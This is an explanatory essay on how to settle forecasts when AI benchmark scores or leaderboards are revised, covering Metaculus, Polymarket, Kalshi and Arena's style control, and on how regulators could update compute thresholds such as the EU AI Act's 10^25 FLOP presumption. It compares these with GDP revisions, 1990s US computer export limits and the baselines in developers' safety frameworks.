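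*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, measured on the Epoch index, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Changing the anchors' assigned scores would not affect that finding, but new benchmarks that separate the strongest models differently could. Anyone who cites the finding should therefore save the version of the index it was based on.

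Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which reached version 5 in October 2026, averages a model's results on a chosen set of tests, so no model serves as an anchor. Within a version, the tests and their weights are frozen, and adding a new model doesn't change the others' scores. A new version can change the tests, which may move every score at once. Suppose a model scores 80% on an easy test and 40% on each of two harder ones. An equal average of the easy test and one hard test gives it 60. Replacing the easy test with the other hard one lowers its score to 40, although its abilities haven't changed.

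A chart that joins scores from different versions would show this as a collapse. To prevent that, the keeper can calculate new-version scores for as many old models as possible and restart the chart from those scores. It should also publish both scores for the models it has tested on both versions, so that users can link the old scores to the new ones.

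## Settling forecasts when the source is revised or the outcome was misjudged

Corrections like METR's also matter to people who have made forecasts about the corrected number. Suppose people on a forecasting site predict whether any AI system will score above 90% on a benchmark's leaderboard by 31 December. In January an administrator records the answer as No, and in March a forecaster complains that it should have been Yes.

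The administrator may have misread the leaderboard, which showed a model at 91% on the day. In that case the recorded outcome was an error, and the site should correct it.

But perhaps the leaderboard showed the model at 88% on 31 December, and the benchmark's maintainer raised the score to 91% in February after fixing the answer key. The administrator read the page correctly. Whether No is still the right outcome depends on what the question was about, the score shown that day or the model's actual ability, and many questions don't make this clear.

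Or the keeper may have changed the method in October, for example by letting models use a calculator, and the model passed 90% only because of the change. People who forecast in September were predicting a different measure from the one the administrator read. If the keeper still publishes scores without the calculator, the administrator can use those. Otherwise, annulling the question may be fairest.

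### How a changed outcome affects scores

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Alice gave the benchmark question 80% and Ben gave it 30%.

| Forecast | Score if the outcome is No | Score if it is Yes |
|---|---|---|
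| Alice, 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Ben, 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Ben is well ahead until the administrator changes the outcome to Yes, which puts Alice ahead.

Changing the outcome moves the gap between two people's scores by twice the difference between their forecasts, here 2 × 0.5, or 1 point. A wrong outcome therefore distorts rankings most on questions where forecasters disagreed. If Ben had said 78%, both scores would still have changed a great deal, but the gap between them would have moved by only 0.04.

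Over 200 questions, a shift of 1 point on one question changes the gap between two average scores by 0.005, which can be more than the original gap. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.107 for a prediction that weighted forecasters by skill and 0.108 for its ordinary community prediction, a gap of 0.001.

Expected errors in judging outcomes also change what people forecast. Under the Brier score, forecasters get the best average score by reporting their real belief about what the administrator will record. Someone who is 95% sure of an event, but expects the administrator to get 5% of outcomes wrong, should forecast 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. For anyone using the forecast to learn about AI, that number partly reflects the administrator's expected error rate.

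Annulment has a similar effect when it is more likely after one answer than the other. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model scores above 90% on a benchmark, but in half of those cases the keeper retires the benchmark before the deadline and the site annuls the question. That leaves a 30% chance of Yes and a 40% chance of No. Since annulled questions aren't scored, the best forecast is 30/70, or 43%, although the event has a 60% chance. Metaculus warns about the related problem of questions that can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled.

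### When Metaculus changes an outcome

A site that mostly awards points can revise outcomes retroactively because it can recalculate the points. The misread leaderboard clearly meets the Metaculus test for changing an outcome, because the No resolution was wrong on the information available at the time. The keeper's February increase to the score doesn't meet that test, since the administrator was right on the information available in January.

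A forecasting question can include its own rule for handling later revisions. Metaculus gives the example of an election question that resolves on the first reported result and re-resolves if the final count differs. This gives forecasters quick feedback while keeping the permanent record correct.

Metaculus applies a higher standard to claims that a question's wording was unclear or its outcome wrong if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This seems sensible, since a forecaster who has just lost points has a reason to look for ambiguities. The delay should matter less for a plain misreading of the source, which anyone can check against a saved copy of the page.

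When a question's source fails, Metaculus administrators have to decide whether the question is about what that source will publish or about the world, with the source serving only as a convenient approximation. A question about the number of COVID-19 deaths according to the US Centers for Disease Control is of the second kind. Unless a question specifies otherwise, Metaculus tries to replace a defunct, obsolete or inadequate source with a functional equivalent.

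People can disagree about what counts as "inadequate". After Epoch AI's notice about FrontierMath in May 2026, an administrator could have called the old scores inadequate and waited for the corrected ones. Forecasters who had studied the old scores could have objected that they were predicting the leaderboard, including its errors. A question writer can prevent this dispute by stating that the question tracks Epoch AI's published scores, whether or not they are correct.

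Metaculus can annul a question if events overturn an assumption behind it, and one assumption it lists is that a source's method will stay the same. Its administrators can also clarify an open question, and they are most willing to do so early, when few forecasts depend on the old wording. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage changes after a question opens, and any changes normally appear in the question's text and comments.

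Reversing an outcome can be expensive even for Metaculus, because its tournaments divide cash prizes by forecasters' scores. An organiser who expects the source to revise its figures could withhold the prize money until the final figures are out.

### When money has changed hands

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy Yes contracts, which pay $1 if an event happens, or No contracts, which pay $1 if it doesn't. The people who took the other side fund the winners' payouts. If a market pays the holders of 1,000 No contracts and the answer later turns out to have been Yes, the market has to recover $1,000 from people who may have spent it, find another $1,000, or leave the Yes holders unpaid.

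Polymarket checks outcomes before it pays out. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, which they lose if they are wrong. Others then have two hours to dispute it by posting a bond of the same size. A first dispute leads to a second proposal, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote by people who hold UMA, a digital token. The process takes about two hours if nobody objects and four to six days if it goes to a vote. Winners can then redeem their contracts, and Polymarket's rules include no step for reversing the result.

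This gives people time to catch a misreading, but not an error in the source. Epoch AI took more than a year to discover how many of FrontierMath's problems were faulty.

Kalshi decides outcomes itself, and its *Market Outcomes* page estimates that this can take from one hour to more than twelve. A committee of its board can make binding decisions in disputed cases, but traders can't appeal to an independent body, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. If Kalshi can't determine the outcome because of missing data or some other problem, it can divide the money between the two sides in a way it considers fair.

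After the 2026 Super Bowl, traders disagreed over whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" in the halftime show. She danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone. Polymarket paid the Yes side. Kalshi, according to the law firm Steptoe, froze trading and settled at the last traded price, paying $0.26 for each Yes contract and $0.74 for each No. One trader filed a complaint with the federal regulator, seeking about $3,700.

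Settling at the last price uses the market's final estimate in place of the outcome. Unlike annulment on a forecasting site, it leaves some people with gains and others with losses. Someone who had bought No at $0.90 lost 16 cents on each contract, although Kalshi never decided that No was wrong.

Another dispute shows why a question should state whether its deadline applies to the event or to the news of it. Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. That day Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline would not count. UMA holders then upheld No with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). A second market with a 30 June deadline settled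 Yes after the same disclosure, according to Coin Insider's *Polymarket Splits Strategy BTC Sale Markets*.

Polymarket allows such notes only if they don't change the fundamental intent of the question, and traders who had bet on Yes thought this one did. They have a good case, since the sale happened in May. The same dispute could easily arise over AI if a developer tests a model on 30 December and publishes the score on 3 January.

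### The "best AI model" markets

Polymarket and Kalshi also run monthly markets on which AI model is best, and both settle them from the Arena leaderboard. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows users two models' answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. Its operators have changed the leaderboard several times while these contracts were open.

The largest change concerned style. Users tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, so a model can gain votes through presentation. On 28 August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, added an optional adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. In a simplified version with length as the only style feature, the chance that users prefer model A's answer to model B's is

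σ(a − b + c × z)

Here a and b are the models' strengths, σ is the S-shaped curve from earlier sections, and c measures how much users prefer longer answers. The variable z is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their total length. Without style control, the last term is missing.

Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, and its answers are 600 words long while B's are 200. A's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, so without style control a − b is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. With style control, z is 400/800, or 0.5. If c is 1, we subtract 0.5 from 0.41 to adjust for length, which makes a − b about −0.09. B is then the stronger model and would win about 52% of contests between answers of equal length.

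Real rankings moved the same way, with GPT-4o-mini falling below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising substantially. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, for instance when they explain the reasoning, so the adjustment could remove some real quality. The two settings measure different things, so switching between them changes the definition of "best" rather than correcting an error.

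By September 2025 style control had become the default. Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?* reproduces a contract for that month that used the leaderboard "set to default (style control on)". Other contracts required style control to be off, including Polymarket's main contract for August 2025, which Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces.

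Whether style control was on or off may have decided the winner for August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, led the leaderboard in early results, according to *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The contract with style control off paid out on Google. It used the leaderboard from 31 August, so votes cast after the early results could also explain the difference.

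Contracts that specify the leaderboard setting leave little to dispute, but they can still surprise a trader who reads only the title. The December 2026 contracts on both markets use the leaderboard with style control removed, which isn't the ranking visitors see first. Robinhood addressed this in *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* by telling traders which box to tick.

Arena also changed what "rank" means. Previously, models could share a rank if their scores were too close to separate statistically. Arena now gives each model its own rank, in order of score, and shows the uncertainty as a range of possible ranks. When Arena made this change, Polymarket's contracts had moved, or were moving, from settling on score to settling on rank. The June 2026 contract in Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* settles on rank and breaks ties by score.

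With that tiebreak, the contract settles the same way under both ranking methods. Under the old method, a model ranked below first only if another model's whole range of uncertainty lay above its own. This could never happen to the model with the highest score, so that model was always first or tied for first, and won any tie. Under the new method, it ranks first outright. If the contract had broken ties alphabetically by company, Anthropic could have won under the old method and Google under the new one, with no change in any score.

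The two markets can disagree even when they use the same leaderboard and the same setting. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) notes that on 31 December Kalshi will read the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon. Kalshi's contracts also name individual models, while Polymarket's name companies. In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, but Kalshi's contracts for every model it had listed settled No.

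Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract, changes to the leaderboard after the contract expires do not count. If Arena discovered in January that fake votes had put the wrong model first in December, Kalshi would not have to pay anyone again. The contract names LMSYS as its source, but the leaderboard has since moved to a separate company, LMArena, now called Arena. A good contract should also cover changes to the source's owner or name.

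A forecast question should also name the exact page that will be used to settle it. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that a model in the top ten on Arena's website was missing from the dataset Arena publishes elsewhere. An employee then updated the dataset by hand. Until then, two careful people could have checked Arena's rankings on the same day and reached different answers, depending on which source they used.

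### First release or later figures

Economists have long faced the same choice when they score forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. US statisticians publish a first estimate about a month after each quarter ends, when much of the data is still missing, and then revise it for years.

The revisions can be large. The US economy shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, according to the first estimate. The July 2011 revision changed that figure to 8.9%. A forecast of a 4% fall missed by 0.2 points on the first estimate and by 4.9 on the revised one, while a forecast of an 8% fall missed by 4.2 points at first and by 0.9 after the revision.

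The economists Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a real-time dataset at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia that stores each vintage of the main US statistics, so researchers can look up the figures available on a given date. They can use it to score old forecasts and to test forecasting methods fairly, since a method given revised data has an advantage that no forecaster had at the time.

Scoring forecasts against the first release rewards people for predicting what the statisticians will publish, including any predictable error. A forecaster who knows that the first figure tends to miss sudden downturns does best by predicting the mistaken figure. The advantage is that forecasts can be scored sooner, and traders often care most about the first figure because markets react to it.

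Settling forecasts against later vintages of the data rewards people who understood the economy better, but later vintages also include changes of definition. In 2013 US statisticians began to count research and development as investment, which also raised GDP for past years. A correct forecast of the level of GDP in 2012 under the old definition now looks too low. A sensible compromise is to use the last vintage before such a change, or one from a fixed time after the first release. Some price indices do not have this problem because statisticians do not revise them after publication.

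The first published value of an AI measurement is often a good basis for settling a market but a poor one for a long-term record of who forecasts well. A forecaster who had predicted METR's corrected figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 deserves credit in a study of forecasting skill, but a market that had already paid out on the original 14.5 hours could do little to change its payouts.

### Wording a question about time horizons

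Metaculus recommends a check that it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. The author imagines handing the question to a clairvoyant, who should be able to see the future and answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI reach a 24-hour time horizon by mid-2027?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whose estimate to use, which version and on what date. A better question might read:

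> At 12:00 UTC on 30 June 2027, will the main chart on METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* give any AI model a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours? The administrator will use METR's central estimate from version 1.1 or, if METR has published a newer version by then, from the newest one. If METR gives only a minimum for a model, the model counts if that minimum is at least 24 hours. The administrator will save a copy of the page at the stated time. If the page is offline, the administrator will use the first working copy within 14 days, and failing that the last archived copy from before the deadline. Only corrections that METR published before the copy was made count, whether or not METR changed the version number. If the copy shows that the administrator misread the page, the administrator will change the outcome and recalculate the scores. The administrator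 will annul the question only if METR has stopped publishing 50% time horizons or no copy of the page is available.

The question specifies the main chart because METR has kept an old figure in the FAQ on its page. The question also includes a rule on minimums because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and may decline to give an exact number.

The version rule is the hardest to get right. If only version 1.1 counted, the question could resolve No simply because METR had started testing new models on a harder set of tasks. If the administrator annulled the question whenever a new version appeared, fast progress would make annulment more likely, which would give forecasters a reason to make their forecasts too low. Using the newest version avoids both problems, but then a change in METR's method could decide the answer, since estimates can change as much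 as they did between versions 1.0 and 1.1.

An author who cares mainly about the pace of progress could add a second question that uses only version 1.1 and a threshold below 16 hours, with a deadline a few months away. A market would also need a different rule for mistakes, since it can't easily take back payouts. It could publish the saved copy and wait a week for objections before paying anyone.

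## Changing a compute threshold in law

A regulator can't easily undo the effects of a wrong compute threshold by changing it later. If the threshold was too low, companies have already paid for tests they should not have needed, and raising it will not refund them. Lowering a threshold that was too high will not make up for safety tests that were never run.

### What the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold does

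The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, and classifies it as a model "with systemic risk" unless the provider can rebut that presumption. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins, because its two weeks to notify the Commission start as soon as it learns that the model will pass the threshold. The provider can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the classification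 depends on the model's capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons. The provider therefore has to show that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the class, while the Commission has to show that a model below it does.

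The guidelines also address the phrase "the most advanced", which has no date attached and so left it unclear whether the class changes as the technology improves. The Commission "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities" and expects the required level to rise over time. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own reading. On that reading, the presumption becomes less accurate each year the threshold stays at 10^25.

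### Estimating a model's training compute

For many language models, the guidelines accept a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

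Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Its estimate is 6 × 1.5×10^11 × 10^13, or 9×10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold. The guidelines allow any method the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The true figure could be anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25, so a company could estimate in good faith, follow the guidelines and still have a model over the threshold.

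With a 30% margin of error, a model with an estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI gives figures above the threshold for 25 models, and six of those figures fall in that range.

The company can also estimate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. Suppose it used 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 26 days. At 40% of that speed, the total is again about 9×10^24 FLOP. At 45%, it is 1.01×10^25.

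The rules about what to count can matter as much as the measurement. Suppose the company produced some of the 10 trillion tokens by generating 5 trillion with another model of the same size and discarding most of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 1.5×10^11 × 5×10^12, or 1.5×10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, all of this compute counts, including the compute used for the discarded tokens, so the total rises to 1.05×10^25 FLOP. If the company had used synthetic text that was already public, it could have left out the compute that produced it.

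Providers may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from a stronger one's outputs. This keeps the accounting manageable, but a provider can then report low compute for a small model that has much of a large model's ability.

Outsiders have little chance of catching a wrong estimate near the threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a model's true compute were 9×10^24, an error of that size would give an estimate of about 4×10^24 or 2×10^25. A company close to the threshold would be wise to notify the Commission and then contest the classification, because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to give a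 required notification.

### The dispute over updating the number

By the summer of 2025 several governments wanted a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing for one to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold in combination with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already lets providers rebut the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a stronger or clearer version. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

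In October the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, announced a collection of studies by outside experts. In one of them, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They thought the existing threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

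The Commission then listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 and gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

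Legislators had an obvious opportunity to change the threshold when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, but they did not. The official text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, has no amendments between Articles 50 and 56, so Article 51, which contains the threshold, stayed the same. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also inspect models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In September *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the use of trained models, still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

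The Commission has in effect frozen the threshold while acknowledging that it needs review. Waiting did less harm before August 2026, because nobody could be fined. Now, each month of delay is another month in which companies must do compliance work or face legal risk because of a threshold that many of the people involved consider outdated.

The Commission can start a revision alone through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative process. The act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate for the largest training runs in which compute increases by a factor of 4.6 a year. At that rate, the compute used in the largest run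 grows by about half in three months and doubles in six, so a threshold that was right when the Commission adopted it would be somewhat low when it took effect.

### Too many models or too few

The main argument for a higher threshold is the number of models covered. Epoch AI counted 33 models up to mid-2025 but gave no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3. The figures for the other 25 show which of them different thresholds would have covered at the time.

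| Threshold | Models covered, of the 25 with a figure |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 |
| A tenth of the largest known run (4.6×10^25 FLOP) | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 |

The two models above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Erben and colleagues want a threshold that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered too many models for that purpose, and 10^26 FLOP probably covered too few.

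The number of models above 10^26 FLOP is growing quickly, however. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, roughly as many as it had found above 10^25 in mid-2025. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore have delayed reaching that number by only about a year and a half. The projection is uncertain, with a conservative scenario of about 10 models and an aggressive one of about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, against 165 above 10^25. If regulators want to keep the number of models above the threshold manageable, they need a rule for raising it repeatedly.

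Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep the focus on leading models without a new political decision each time the largest run grows. But a company planning a training run would not know which threshold would apply, since a rival could announce a larger run halfway through. A false or exaggerated claim about one run could also exempt many other models. As an alternative, the study suggests following the trend across several leading models, which is less sensitive to a single claim. The Commission could then publish next year's threshold in advance.

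The case for a lower threshold rests on better algorithms. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take only 3.7×10^23 three years later. To keep covering that capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold about 27-fold. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A threshold at 3.7×10^23 might therefore cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless, so compute alone is a poor way to track a fixed level of danger for long.

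Training compute also omits inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. For the earlier 150-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer takes about 3×10^14 operations. If the model reasons for a million tokens first, the total is about 3×10^17. The longer reasoning can make the model far better at hard problems, but it doesn't change the training compute. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares attaches a duty to inference. Citing Pistillo and Villalobos, it also lists other ways to reach leading capabilities while staying below a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

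Adding inference compute to the total would create a different problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether a model crosses the threshold would then depend partly on how people use it. The same model could be exempt when one customer asks for short answers and regulated when another lets it reason for hours. The paper also notes that the danger may be limited, because a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute.

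Leaving the threshold unchanged also has advantages. A company can work out before training whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to it, which it can't do with a test of capabilities. Every company faces the same threshold, and later competitors aren't excused from rules that earlier companies have already built teams to comply with. However, CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, regards thresholds based on a single number as a significant departure from the principle that law should not favour particular technologies.

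Epoch AI puts the French company Mistral's two listed models at 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt both and still cover Grok-3, so France has an obvious interest in the outcome. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and outside experts recommended the same number.

On balance, the evidence favours a higher threshold with regular updates, because the class is meant to contain the most advanced models and 10^25 FLOP no longer identifies them. But a higher threshold would leave more models that the Commission can cover only through designation, so it would be risky to raise it while postponing work on the criteria for designating smaller models.

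Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes finding such models by combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into a simple measure of capability. That would catch an efficient small model that a compute threshold misses, but errors in the benchmarks' answer keys could affect which companies have legal duties. A first decision before training would probably still have to rely on compute, with benchmarks as a check once the model exists.

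### What happens to models already classified

A legislature can't revise past duties the way a benchmark's maintainer can regrade last year's answers after correcting the answer key. If it lowered a compute threshold retroactively, a company would be guilty of not having tested a model in 2025, when no rule required the test. Laws that impose burdens therefore normally apply only from a future date.

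Raising a threshold retroactively is less unfair than lowering it, because it removes duties instead of creating them. But it can't refund what companies spent on compliance, and it would reward those that ignored the rule over those that obeyed it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles offenders to a lighter penalty if the law introduces one after the offence. A company that failed to notify the Commission of a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP might argue, after a rise to 10^26, that it should no longer be fined. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, partly because fines under the AI Act are not formally criminal penalties.

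The Commission's guidelines already separate past and future effects in individual cases. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that a model does not belong in the class, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but earlier breaches remain breaches. If the Commission rejects the argument, or if the provider failed to notify it, the duties apply from the moment the model first met the condition. When the Commission designates a model that is below the threshold, the duties begin only when it informs the provider, who could not have known sooner.

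Article 51 has no transitional rule for a change to the threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP. But that model might still be among the most advanced, and its provider might be partway through investigating a serious incident. The delegated act should therefore state whether such models leave the systemic-risk class automatically, on what date, and which unfinished duties remain.

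If the Commission ever lowered the threshold, providers of existing models would need time to comply. The AI Act set a precedent by applying its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 but giving providers of models already on the market until 2 August 2027. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list were released before August 2025, so the later deadline applies to them. If the Commission raises the threshold, doing so well before that deadline would let their providers avoid compliance work that may soon become pointless.

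The Commission can revise its record of models retroactively, although it can't do the same with providers' duties. Providers report their compute to two significant figures, so the Commission can recount how many models were above any threshold in any year. It should keep those figures for models that leave the systemic-risk class. Otherwise the number of systemic-risk models would appear to drop sharply in the year of the change, and nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the new threshold.

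### Revision rules in American law

The first US compute threshold was easier to change or abolish than the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and directed the Commerce Department to regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

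California used the same number in SB 53, its September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, and added a regular review. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition applies to them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the number.

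The European Commission can change its threshold fairly quickly, but Article 51 requires it to do so only "when necessary", with no date and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, no formula. California has a date but no quick way to act on the advice. A stronger rule would set an annual deadline for an official who has the power to change the threshold, and would require the official to publish reasons for keeping the existing number.

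California also limits the burden on small companies without changing the compute threshold. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A similar rule in the EU might address some of the French and German concerns, although a small company can also build a dangerous model.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. As chips become cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a dollar threshold rises automatically when measured in FLOP. A dollar threshold is also harder to check, because the cost depends on whether a company rents or owns its chips and on what it paid for them. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the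 distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have closed a gap that the EU's accounting rules leave open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, including a new state office that will publish annual reports.

### Export limits on computers

US officials had the same problem with computers in the 1990s. To keep powerful machines out of foreign weapons programmes, the government required a licence to export any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limits below applied to a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia.

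| Change announced | Limit for military buyers | Limit for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold for military buyers and 27-fold for civilian ones in just over six years, but it did not change between 1995 and 1999. In 1997 Congress made revision harder by passing a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise that figure only after giving Congress 180 days' notice.

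The delay caused obvious problems in 1999. The increase announced in July could not change the notification rule until January 2000. In August Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster versions exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Exporters had to report sales of an ordinary office computer and wait while officials checked for objections, which left officials less time to review machines that might have mattered for weapons. In 2000 Congress shortened the waiting period to 60 days.

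Raising the limits quickly had risks too. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, criticised the 1995 decision in a 1998 report. It found that the study behind the decision had not properly examined how countries of concern could use faster computers for military purposes. Officials had good evidence that the machines were becoming common, but much less evidence about whether they were harmless. Similarly, participants in the EU debate know fairly well how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP, but not how dangerous those models are.

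By 2006 the unit, MTOPS, was a poor guide to the performance of newer processors and of large machines built from many ordinary chips. The government replaced it with "weighted teraflops", the sum of the processors' speeds at high-precision arithmetic, each multiplied by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised type common in supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

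The change from MTOPS to weighted teraflops redefined the measure instead of just raising the limit. No single factor converts 190,000 MTOPS into weighted teraflops, because the conversion depends on the type of processor. To find out whether the new rule was stricter, someone would have to rate the same computers under both measures. The EU would face the same problem if it replaced training compute with benchmark scores or added inference compute to the total. It could reduce the confusion by first calculating both the old and new measures for the models that providers have already reported.

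More recent limits on AI chips show how quickly companies adapt to a published number. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of chips that had high processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the government dropped the limit on connection speed and set limits on total processing power and on processing power relative to the chip's size, which covered the A800. The new rule applied only to later exports, so buyers kept the chips Nvidia had already delivered.

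## Fixing or updating the baseline of a safety case

Nobody knows the yearly chance that someone will build a biological weapon, so developers rely on comparisons like the earlier one between novices with a model and novices without one. The result depends heavily on what the group without the model can use.

Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the tools available in 2021, 25% with the best AI models already on sale, and 28% with a new model. The new model adds 18 percentage points to the 2021 baseline and 3 points to the current one. Both numbers are correct. But if six developers sell models of about this strength, each can truthfully report that its own model adds 3 points or less, and no safety case covers the 18 points that the models have jointly added since 2021.

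### The dates in current frameworks

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures that help against a "baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. For AI that improves AI, the baseline is OpenAI researchers' productivity in 2024, and a model is High if its effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

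METR's template framework for developers whose models are behind the leaders also ties its baseline to a date. It suggests that such models should stay below the frontier of early 2024.

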